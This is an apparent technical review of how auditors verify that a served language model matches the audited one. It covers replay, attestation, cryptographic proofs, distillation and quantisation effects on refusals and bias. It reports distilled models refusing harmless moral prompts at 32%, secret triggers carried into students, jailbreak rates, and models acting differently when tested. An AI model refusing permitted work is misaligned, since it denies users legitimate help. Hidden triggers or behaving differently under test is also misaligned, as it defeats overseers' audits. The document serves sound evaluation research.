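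A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show which file a server is using. If the provider uses deterministic kernels, the auditor can find out by replaying a request on matching hardware and software.

Exact replay is very good at catching occasional substitution. If a provider uses another model for 10% of requests and this always changes the output, replaying 29 randomly chosen requests gives a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider does this for 1% of requests, the auditor must replay 299 for the same chance. Replay needs far less data than the text-only tests because a single mismatch is enough to detect substitution, while in those tests a substituted reply could pass for an unusual reply from the right model.

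These numbers are based on the assumption that the auditor chooses which requests to replay from real traffic after the provider has answered them, so the provider can't treat test requests differently. But replaying real traffic requires giving the auditor access to users' conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted even its own engineers' access to conversations, which slowed the search for the 2025 bugs.

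### Hardware that reports what it is running

Hardware attestation doesn't require the auditor to repeat the computation. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The hardware takes a hash of the software and weights as they load, and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The user compares the signed hash with the one from the audit.

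Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H100 GPU running Llama 3 8B. With one request at a time, throughput fell 15%, from 117 tokens per second to 99. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how providers work, it fell only 3%. The delay before the first token increased by 9% with one request and 16% with 64.

Other requirements are therefore bigger obstacles than cost. The provider needs suitable chips and has to let outsiders, or at least someone they trust, inspect the software, because a hash of unknown code is useless. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

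Attestation verifies what was loaded, but not whether it works correctly. If Anthropic had run its faulty sampling code in a protected environment, the hardware would have correctly reported the hash of the faulty code, and an auditor who had approved that version would have seen nothing wrong.

### Proofs that a particular reply is correct

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check a computation without repeating it or trusting the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and prevents the provider from switching weights later. With each reply, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produced that output from the prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights, so the provider could keep them secret.

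Until recently such proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with seven billion weights. They also cite zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. They repeat an estimate that 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. A provider can instead prove one pass over the finished reply. If zkLLM's 803 seconds cover 2,048 tokens, the length used in a later test of the system, proving takes about 0.4 seconds per token.

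Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a reply from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. That is 0.023 seconds per token, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2,646 seconds above, for a model more than four times as large. The proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times where a comparison is available.

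Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a secret model, so the system is meant for open models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It works on a Llama 4 model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. But by default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and certifies only the token that follows it, so each certified token takes about nine seconds at that speed.

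### The model in the proof is not the audited model

These proofs require exact integer arithmetic, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds as it goes. Solberg therefore converts the model to an integer-only version, which the provider has to serve. The proof shows that the reply came from the integer version, but not that this version behaves like the original model.

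The integer and 16-bit versions of a model are noticeably different. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original had the same most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that, for FlashProve, the integer model's choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

Benchmark scores are closer, with the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. Still, a loss of 1.6 points would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin only if churn on the full exam was below about 8%. A developer could avoid this problem by auditing the integer model. Otherwise, the proof has to come with a test that the integer model is equivalent to the audited one.

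The proofs also leave out much of the serving system. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proof systems cover only the model's own computation for a single request. In the Kimi K2 case, a proof could have shown that the model computed its response correctly even though the prompt was badly formatted.

Some researchers have reduced the overhead by checking only part of each computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, the verifier picks some of them, and the provider must reveal those and show that they match the commitment. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on Llama 2 7B. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues report in *TensorCommitments* (2026) that their version adds less than 1% to the provider's computing time.

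Checking only part of the computation takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. Baser and colleagues describe theirs as statistical, because an error in an unchecked part can go unnoticed. Almost any check would reveal that a provider had quantised every layer, but a change to only a few values is more likely to be missed.

All certificates of this kind rest on assumptions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that these assumptions can fail even when the cryptography is sound. A proof that the certified model is in use is also only as informative as the audit that certified it.

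### Proving that two networks agree on every input

Formal verification can, in principle, prove equivalence instead of identity. Given two networks f and g, the verifier chooses a region of inputs and a margin ε and tries to prove that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region

This is much stronger than a statistical result, which allows for exceptions among inputs that the tester didn't sample.

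Consider two networks with a single neuron each, one with a weight of 1.04 and the other with that weight rounded to 1.00:

f(x) = max(0, 1.04x)

g(x) = max(0, 1.00x)

Let x be between −1 and 1. A simple method bounds each output separately. Since f is between 0 and 1.04 and g is between 0 and 1, this gives only that f − g is between −1 and 1.04. A better method bounds the difference directly. Both outputs are zero when x is negative, and f − g is 0.04x when x is positive, so the difference never exceeds 0.04.

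The calculation gets much harder as networks grow. Each neuron of this type is either off, with an output of zero, or on, and the formula for the network's output depends on which neurons are on. Two networks with 50 neurons each can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, or replace exact ranges with wider ones that are quicker to calculate. But the extra width builds up from layer to layer, until the ranges are too wide to prove any useful margin.

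These methods are far from working on language models, which have billions of weights and multiply activations by each other, an operation that is harder to bound than multiplying activations by fixed weights. A useful input region is also hard to define. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no simple mathematical region contains just the ones that ask for something dangerous. A proof about ideal arithmetic also doesn't automatically apply to a server that rounds its results. For now, formal equivalence proofs are realistic for small networks with a few well-understood inputs, such as simple controllers.

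### What each method needs, and what a quantised model still lacks

| Method | What it requires | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights for the verifier; the provider's seed and sampling method, unless the temperature is zero | The verifier found no deviation beyond the accepted range |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights for the verifier; fingerprints from the provider | The right model processed the text |
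| Exact replay | Weights for the verifier; deterministic kernels, matching hardware and records of real requests | The replayed outputs are identical |
| Hardware attestation | Special chips and software that outsiders can check | The approved files were loaded |
| Cryptographic proof | A commitment to the weights, an integer version of the model and extra computing | The committed model produced this reply |
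| Formal equivalence | Both sets of weights and a defined region of inputs | The outputs stay within the margin throughout the region |

An outside auditor can use the first three methods on a closed model only if the developer shares the weights. The developer can always use them to check its own servers, which would have been useful to Anthropic in 2025.

A provider that openly serves an 8-bit model will fail any identity check against the audited 16-bit checkpoint, even if the two behave almost identically. It can pass a check against the 8-bit file's own hash, which shows that the server is using that file. An equivalence test is still needed to show that the file behaves enough like the audited checkpoint.

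Combining the two makes the equivalence test easier. Once the auditor can confirm which file a server is using, it can test that file on its own machines, where it can see every logit and run as many prompts as its compute allows. It doesn't have to work through an API that returns only text, or repeat the whole test whenever the provider might have changed something.

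## Distilled models

A distilled model, or student, has its own weights and is linked to its teacher only through training, which pushes its outputs towards the teacher's on one set of prompts. Its behaviour on other prompts depends partly on what it had learnt before distillation.

Developers distil language models in two main ways. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text generated by the teacher. In logit distillation, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry far more information than the text alone.

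Neither method gives the student much practice in behaviour that the training prompts rarely bring up. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues that a student can therefore match its teacher's general performance but differ in truthfulness and ethics. The paper's experiments test a way of repairing students and don't measure that difference, but they show that ethics and general performance can change separately. The repair improved a measure of ethical preferences by 5% to 9%, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by less than 2%.

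### Matching accuracy without matching answers

Fidelity is how closely a student reproduces its teacher's individual outputs, as opposed to its overall accuracy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that fidelity can be surprisingly low. They measured how often teacher and student image classifiers chose the same label for a new image. Agreement was over 99% for a tiny network on handwritten digits, but only about 77% for a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, even though that student and teacher had exactly the same design.

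The student's size therefore couldn't explain the disagreement, and more training images helped only a little. The main problem was that training didn't find weights that matched the teacher, though such weights existed. Even on the images used for distillation, agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. It reached almost 100% only when the researchers started the student close to the teacher's final weights, which a developer who wants a smaller model can't do. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students with the same design as their teachers never reached full agreement.

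Agreement between a student and its teacher should be compared with a baseline, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are right on 95% and 75% of items must agree on at least 70% of them. As a baseline, Stanton and colleagues trained other students to imitate a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. An auditor who has tested a random sample of the relevant prompts doesn't need to know why the models agree. But if they agree only because both find the right answer, the auditor has no reason to expect agreement on prompts without a single right answer, such as a borderline request for medical advice.

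Language models show a similar pattern. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and tested them on 19 tasks. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, small Qwen students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 89.1% of questions in one set and 94.5% in the other. Even students that performed well didn't necessarily follow the teacher's reasoning steps, which is a problem if the audit relied on the teacher's written reasoning.

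Some of the agreement comes from distillation itself. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of networks that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments, compares each student with the same network trained without a teacher. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from the teacher in all 30 pairs tested, by more than half on average. The students also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes.

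### Comparisons that are still possible

A tester can put the same questions to both models and run the paired tests used for quantised models. At a churn of 20%, showing equivalence within two percentage points takes about 4,300 questions, compared with about 3,000 at 14%. Both figures assume that the two models are equally accurate, which is unlikely when the student is much smaller.

Comparing log-probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary. If the teacher has a single token for "unsafe" and the student builds the word from "un" and "safe", their probabilities at that point are for different pieces of text. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) requires that every token number stand for the same text in both models, that both models format conversations identically, and that a set of test conversations produce the same token sequences. It excludes any pair of models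 that fails. When vocabularies differ, a tester can still compare a score that has the same meaning in both models, such as the probability that a request is harmful.

A distilled model can differ greatly from its teacher even when both use the same set of labels. Stanton and colleagues' CIFAR-100 students had an average KL divergence of 0.84 from their teachers. This is over 600 times the per-token divergence between identical language-model weights running in vLLM and SGLang, although the tasks are very different. At 0.84, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the probability of any event differs by at most 65 percentage points, which is too loose to usefully limit behaviour.

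Replay and weight hashes can help show which student a provider is serving, but they can't show that the student matches its teacher, because the two models have different weights.

### Which safety behaviours survive

The most encouraging results come from König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They had two chat models answer harmless prompts, trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers, and tested them with 100 harmful prompts. The students gave only slightly more harmful replies than their teachers. Results are worse when the student starts from a different model:

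| Teacher | Student | Measure | Teacher's rate | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Same model | Harmful replies | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Same model | Harmful replies | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| o1-mini | Llama 3 8B | Successful jailbreaks | 3.1% | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 3 8B | Unsafe replies to medical prompts | 66% | 46% | 86% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence of a match than they look. Treating the two sets of Qwen replies as separate samples gives a 90% interval for the increase of about −3 to 7 percentage points, which is too wide to show equivalence within five points. The students in these rows also started with the same safety training as their teachers, so the result mainly shows that light further training left that safety training in place, not that distillation passed it on.

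The o1-mini result is from *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), where the training was meant to make the students safer. The medical result is from *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), where the student trained only on its teacher's answers but ended up less safe than both the teacher and the model it started from. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that harmless training tasks can also weaken refusals that a student already had.

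Distilled models can do worse on one safety behaviour and better on another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with instruction-trained ones. The distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral prompts, while the instruction-trained models refused 0.5%. But in one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the instruction-trained models.

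Distillation may transfer general tendencies better than refusals. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid the risk. They then trained three smaller models, two from other families, on each version's correct answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. In tests where a business goal conflicted with human safety, the risk-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25% of cases and the risk-avoiding teacher in 56%. The corresponding figures were 31% and 59% for their Qwen2.5-7B students, and 28% and 52% for their Granite students.

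The students therefore kept most of the gap between their teachers, even though the training text contained no harmful requests or refusals. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers and almost disappeared in one pairing. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference in how the students handled openly harmful requests, but the teachers didn't differ significantly on those requests either, so this isn't evidence that refusals fail to transfer.

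König and colleagues also deliberately weakened their teachers' refusals. A Qwen teacher that gave harmful replies to 92% of the prompts produced a student that did so for 60%. With Llama, the rates were 45% for the teacher and 5% for the student. The size of this effect may depend on the training method. König and colleagues used LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such hidden transfer to LoRA.

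A hidden behaviour can transfer to a student model trained on its teacher's logits even if it doesn't transfer to students trained on text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of such requests. The students' training data contained no examples of the triggered refusal. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 5.5% of requests with the trigger, about the same as before distillation, but one trained on the teacher's logits refused 85.5%.

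The same experiment shows how a comparison can miss inherited behaviour. The teachers almost always refused with one fixed sentence, but a search for that sentence found it in none of the students' replies. The students had learnt to refuse in different words, and only a judge model that assessed meaning could detect these refusals.

### One student or a reliable procedure

Most of Mansurov and colleagues' results come from a single training run for each combination of teacher, student and method. A second run with a different random seed would produce different weights and perhaps different behaviour. A paired test can show that one particular student matches its teacher, but a developer has to train several students to support a claim that its distillation procedure reliably produces matching ones and that the next one therefore needs less testing.

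Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate these two claims mathematically. If each run has its own random sample of test questions, the variance of its score is

variance = σ² + v

where σ² is the variance between training runs and v is the noise from having a limited number of questions. Adding questions reduces v but leaves σ² unchanged. To compare two training methods that perform equally well, with an 80% chance of showing equivalence, a researcher needs about

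n = 2 × s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

runs of each method, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across runs and m is the margin.

Their case study compares two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The average AUCs differed by 0.0056, and the margin was 0.01. TOST gave a p-value of 0.33, and the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. With s at 0.0080, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical. Using the formula, the researchers would need 11 runs of each method, or 12 after correcting for having to estimate s. If the true difference were 0.0056, they would need about 42.

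In distillation the teacher is fixed and only the students vary, so the factor of 2 disappears. If students' scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point and the margin is also one point, the developer would need nine students by the formula, or about 11 with the correction.

This would show only that the average student matches the teacher. If students' scores follow a bell curve centred on the teacher's score, with a standard deviation of one point, 16% of students will still be more than one point worse. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of students match, the developer would have to train 59 students and find that all of them match. Knopov and Shvai warn that a few runs can easily miss a rare failure, and that the failure rate needs to be estimated separately.

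A developer usually has to estimate s from a small pilot, and an experiment sized from that estimate can show equivalence less often than planned. Knopov and Shvai tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their random seed. They drew five pilot runs per method, used the formula to size the main experiment, and then drew fresh runs for it. The true difference was zero, so the experiment should have shown equivalence 80% of the time. It did so 66% of the time with a margin of 1.73 points and 60% of the time with a margin of one point.

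Two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small. With so few runs, the estimate of s is more often too low than too high. This collection also contains a minority of unusually bad networks, and a pilot of ten runs includes none of the worst 5% about 60% of the time. Using the upper 80% confidence bound for the pilot's variance raised the success rates to 80% and 78%, but it also raised the average number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50 and from 77 to 121.

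None of these networks were distilled. The variation between runs also depends heavily on the task. For one set of language models trained with the same recipe, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one task and 6.1 on another. A developer therefore has to measure this variation for its own procedure and for each safety behaviour it wants to make a claim about.

### Which audit findings might carry over

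The case for applying a teacher's audit results to its student is strongest when the student starts from the same weights and is trained only lightly, as in König and colleagues' experiment. An auditor could then reasonably expect similar results but would still need to confirm them with a test. A finding that the teacher lacks a dangerous skill may also carry over, because the teacher can't demonstrate a skill it doesn't have. But the student may already have learnt the skill elsewhere, and some of Stanton and colleagues' student models were more accurate than their teachers.

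A distilled model's refusals need a fresh audit. The Llama student's jailbreak rate was more than four times o1-mini's 3.1%, so an auditor who assumed the two were equal would have underestimated it. A drug company can skip a human trial for a new strength if it meets conditions such as using the same ingredients in the same proportions. A distilled model can't meet similar conditions, because its weights differ from the teacher's and it may come from a different model family.

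Bad findings about a teacher model are more useful than good ones for auditing its student. If an audit finds a hidden trigger or a willingness to accept harm in the teacher, the auditor should look for the same problem in the student, especially after logit distillation. A good finding about the teacher doesn't justify skipping the same test on the student.

A fresh audit of the student can still reuse the prompts and grading rules from the teacher's audit, which saves work and lets the auditor compare the two models on each prompt. The grading rules have to work when the student shows the same behaviour in different words. The auditor should also test for weaknesses of the model the student started from, since there was no reason to test for these when auditing the teacher.

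## Test prompts that miss what changed: bias in open-ended answers and rare inputs

Comparing two models' outputs, whether benchmark answers, text or log-probabilities, provides evidence only about the kinds of prompt tested. Two studies of social bias in quantised models show how much the choice of prompts can matter.

### Short checks and open questions

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reported that quantised models still passed the usual short safety checks. They refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions. But about one in four of their answers to open questions in eight languages contained a stereotype. In one prompt, somebody planning workshops in Lisbon and Havana asked whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city.

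The models included Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and several smaller ones, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 5, another language model. The share of stereotyped answers stayed between 24% and 27% across the compression levels Ferrara examined, and he warned that the link between compression and bias was uncertain. Whether stereotypes became more common depended on the judge. A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, found a quarter to a third as many as Claude did, and its verdicts didn't correlate with those of two independent judges.

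The December 2026 revision of the underlying paper, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), covers Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision, Gemma-4-31B at six, and Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from the Qwen model. It uses two sets of open-ended prompts. MBTP has 320 loaded questions, 40 in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian. In CEB, the model continues 160 articles that open with a stereotype. Each model answered every prompt five times, and Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether each answer endorsed the stereotype, rebutted it or did something else.

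| Bits per weight | Refuses harmful requests | Unbiased on multiple choice | Endorses stereotype, loaded questions | Endorses stereotype, articles | Rebuts stereotype, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original Qwen) | 99.3% | 95.9% | 29.5% | 7.8% | 85.6% |
| 5.24 | 99.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 9.0% | 87.0% |
| 2.79 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 31.9% | 7.6% | 60.9% |
| 1.13 (Bonsai) | 98.8% | 88.1% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 57.3% |

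On the loaded questions, the original model endorsed a stereotype almost as often as the compressed models did, so compression caused little of the problem that Ferrara first reported. An audit of the original that used only short questions would also have missed the problem. This seems to be a general weakness of short bias tests. According to *StereoTales* (2026), a version of Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, the multiple-choice test in the table, but models that score this well may still express bias when they write freely.

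The articles did show an effect of compression. The rate of rebuttals stayed within five points of the original's down to 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points in every version at 2.8 bits and below. The refusal test barely detected this drop, and BBQ detected it inconsistently. BBQ scores fell by 7.7 points for the 1-bit model and 20 points for a 2.27-bit Qwen, but did not fall for the 2.79-bit Qwen. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports slightly more stereotypes in generated text, especially under aggressive compression.

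The results also depend on what the judge counts. On the loaded questions, the 1-bit model rebutted fewer stereotypes, but it mostly went along with the request instead of endorsing the stereotype, so its endorsement rate barely changed. At 2.79 bits, Qwen often copied the opening of the article and added nothing, and Claude at first counted 55 of these 800 answers as endorsements. Including them would have raised the endorsement rate from 7.6% to 14.5%, nearly twice the original model's.

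Claude probably overcounts rebuttals. In a check of 80 English answers, weighted to represent the full set, it labelled 76% as rebuttals, while a human annotator labelled 47%. But the fall at low precision remains when Ferrara counts only answers that a second judge, Gemini, also labels as rebuttals, and is 30.5 points for the 1-bit model.

Ferrara reports a rise in stereotypes only if it is at least three points and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. No compressed version met both conditions on the loaded questions. This is a test for a difference, and he cautions that finding no rise doesn't establish equivalence. With a three-point margin, two one-sided tests show equivalence for the 5.24-bit Qwen, where the 90% interval for the change is about −0.6 to 2.8 points, but not for the 1-bit model, where it is about −0.7 to 4.3.

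### Flips and uncertainty

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantised versions on 13 bias datasets. Up to 21% of responses changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even where a dataset's total score did not change significantly. Dutta and colleagues had found the same pattern for right and wrong answers.

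The 21% comes from a set of five-turn conversations. The figure was 13% to 14% on two multiple-choice datasets. A safety filter, Llama Guard 3, classified the written replies as biased or unbiased. When a human annotator checked 200 pairs of replies from other datasets, only 64% of the changes the filter reported were real, and 12% of the pairs it marked as unchanged had in fact changed. These errors roughly cancel, so at those rates a reported 21% would correspond to about 23%. Some of these flips may also be noise, since even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same text twice.

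Uncertain answers changed most. Hua and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for the K possible answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ / ln K

With three options, probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% give an entropy of 0.98, while 95%, 3% and 2% give 0.21. Quantisation changed 10% to 20% of answers when entropy was above 0.66, but fewer than 2% in most datasets when it was below 0.33.

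The first version of Ferrara's paper offers a simple explanation. Let m be the unbiased answer's lead over the biased one in logits, and let σ be the typical amount by which quantisation shifts that lead. If the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero,

probability of a flip = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit doubles σ. An answer whose lead is three times σ flips 0.1% of the time. With one bit fewer it flips 7% of the time, and with two fewer, 23%. An answer whose lead is only half of σ already flips 31% of the time. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, so refusals usually have a large lead. They give models less direct training in avoiding stereotypes in long answers.

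Hua and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty causes flips. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model to be more certain about a set of BBQ questions and another to be less certain, then quantised both. The less certain copy changed more of its answers. This supports a causal link, although the extra training may have altered the models in other ways.

A test made up of questions the audited model answers confidently has poor assay sensitivity. On one dataset, where the models chose "can't tell" with near certainty, fewer than 1% of answers changed.

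The total score can also hide opposite changes for different groups. On BBQ, the quantised versions of Qwen2.5 14B gave 10.3% fewer biased responses about short people but 7% more about men.

### What every output test assumes

Suppose P(x) is the share of prompt x in the test-prompt distribution, Q(x) is its share in actual use, and d(x) is the probability that the two models disagree on it. The tester can define disagreement in any way, such as a different verdict or a gap in log-probability above some limit. A test estimates the average

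D(test) = Σ P(x) × d(x)

but the rate that users experience is

D(use) = Σ Q(x) × d(x) = Σ [Q(x) / P(x)] × P(x) × d(x)

The part in square brackets is the density ratio, which is how many times as common a prompt is in use as in the test. If it never exceeds w, then

D(use) ≤ w × D(test)

Suppose a test shows that two models disagree on at most 0.1% of its prompts. Only 10% of those prompts are in languages other than English, compared with 50% of the service's real prompts. These languages are five times as common in use as in the test, so w is 5, and the models disagree on at most 0.5% of real prompts. This bound holds only if the test prompts in each language are a fair sample of the real prompts in that language. For example, short Turkish trivia questions wouldn't represent Turkish requests for medical advice.

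Suppose that conversations of more than 50 turns make up 0.01% of the test and 10% of real use. Then w is 1,000 and the limit is 100%, which any two models would meet. If the test includes no such conversations, w is infinite and the limit gives no information about them, just as the trials of Budeprion XL at 150 mg gave no direct evidence about the 300 mg tablet.

The bound works because a disagreement rate can't be negative. It doesn't work for a change in an average score, where gains and losses can cancel. If quantisation makes a model's answers ten points worse for one group and ten points better for another, a test with equal numbers of prompts about each group finds no average change. In a service where 80% of prompts concern the first group, answers get six points worse on average. Although w is only 1.6 here, the bound misses this drop because it multiplies w by the test's average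 change, which is zero.

A provider or a model can also behave differently under test, or on chosen inputs, than it does in ordinary use.

### No disagreement in 3,000 prompts

Even if the test prompts are a perfect sample of real ones, a rare problem may not appear among them. If two models disagree on a share p of prompts, they agree on all n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

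p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a test finds no disagreement in 3,000 prompts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the disagreement rate. At that bound, a service that answers a billion prompts could produce up to a million disagreements. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions every day.

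A problem that affects one prompt in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 3,000 prompts, but would appear about 100,000 times in a billion prompts. To show that the models disagree on no more than 1,000 of those billion prompts, the tester would need three million prompts with no disagreements.

The rule holds only if the prompts are independent. Ferrara collected 1,600 answers to the loaded questions from only 320 prompts. If two models had agreed on every answer, the upper bound on disagreement for new prompts would be 0.9%, whereas 1,600 independent prompts would give 0.2%.

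Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. For AI models, thoroughness depends partly on the judge. If the judge can't recognise a harmful reply, finding none among 3,000 is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Other languages, long conversations and system prompts

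Many safety tests are mainly in English, which may make quantised models look more stable than they are. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested bias in English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and safety in English, Korean and Arabic. On question-answering tests of bias and harmful requests, quantisation changed scores less in English than in the other languages. But on a test that compares the probabilities of biased and unbiased sentences, scores changed more in English than in French.

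Testing one other language may not be enough either, because *StereoTales*, which covers 23 models in ten languages, found that harmful associations differ between languages. On the loaded questions, French was the only language in which Ferrara's Qwen versions became steadily more biased with compression. The 1-bit model endorsed stereotypes in French 14 points more often than the original, compared with 1.8 points across all languages. Ferrara made 96 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so about five would look significant by chance. The steady rise is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

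Long conversations cause a different problem, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. If the served model words its first reply differently, the two models receive different prompts from the second turn onwards, even if the user types the same messages. A tester can avoid this by giving both models the audited model's earlier replies, but then the test misses situations that arise only from the served model's own mistakes.

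Suppose the served model makes a serious mistake in 1% of turns, and the audited model doesn't. A test that always supplies the audited model's earlier replies would report a disagreement rate of 1%. If the served model continues from its own replies instead, and every mistake spoils the rest of the conversation, 39% of conversations will have gone wrong by the 50th turn. If it corrects its mistakes, the damage will be much smaller. To measure the effect, the tester has to run complete conversations with each model and treat each conversation as one observation.

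The evidence on bias is mixed. Hua and colleagues found the most flips in their five-turn conversations, but Ferrara found no extra drift over three turns. In his test, the change in the stereotype rate from the first turn to the third differed by at most 0.8 points between the original Qwen and its compressed versions. Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions can leave the rate unchanged. Ferrara's comparison also covers only the 719 conversations that all four versions completed. The original completed 958 and the 1-bit model 727, so many conversations that the 1-bit model failed to finish are left out. Neither test covers conversations that last all afternoon.

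A model's reply to a message depends on the system prompt before it, so each new system prompt adds situations to test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes experiments in which additions to a prompt improved some skills and worsened others. The skills included keeping to a strict data format and following instructions. An audit that used one system prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave when a customer writes a different one.

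A large number of user messages doesn't make up for a small number of system prompts. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 messages using ten randomly chosen system prompts and finds no disagreement. The sample size for a claim about system prompts in general is ten, so the models could still disagree under as many as 26% of customers' system prompts.

Settings other than quantisation can also change a model's answers. When Ferrara let the 8-bit Qwen reason in writing before answering, its endorsement rate fell from 29.9% to 17.1%, a much larger change than any that quantisation caused on the same questions. The 8-bit Gemma's rate fell only from 31.1% to 30.2%.

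### Sampling each kind of prompt separately

In stratified sampling, the tester divides prompts into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. The strata might be languages, lengths of conversation or the social groups that the prompts mention. Hua and colleagues recommend testing each social group separately because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives a similar example from medicine, where researchers apply the rule of three to each age and gender group separately.

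If Dₖ is the disagreement rate in stratum k and qₖ is that stratum's share of real use, the overall rate is

D(use) = Σ qₖ × Dₖ

The tester can choose how many prompts to draw from each stratum without distorting this estimate. The overall rate can't exceed the rate in the worst stratum, so if every stratum meets a limit of 0.1%, the whole service meets it even if the mix of users changes.

This protection requires many more prompts. With 20 strata, a tester would need 3,000 prompts without a disagreement in each, or 60,000 in total. Requiring a pass in every stratum doesn't increase the risk of a false pass, for the same reason that the two one-sided tests need no correction. But it makes a truly equivalent model less likely to pass. If each stratum's test has 80% power and the results are independent, such a model passes all 20 only about 1% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing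 them all, an equivalence test on accuracy would need about twice as many prompts per stratum.

Stratified sampling also works only for differences that the tester has thought of. If nobody creates a stratum for long conversations, the test may still contain too few of them.

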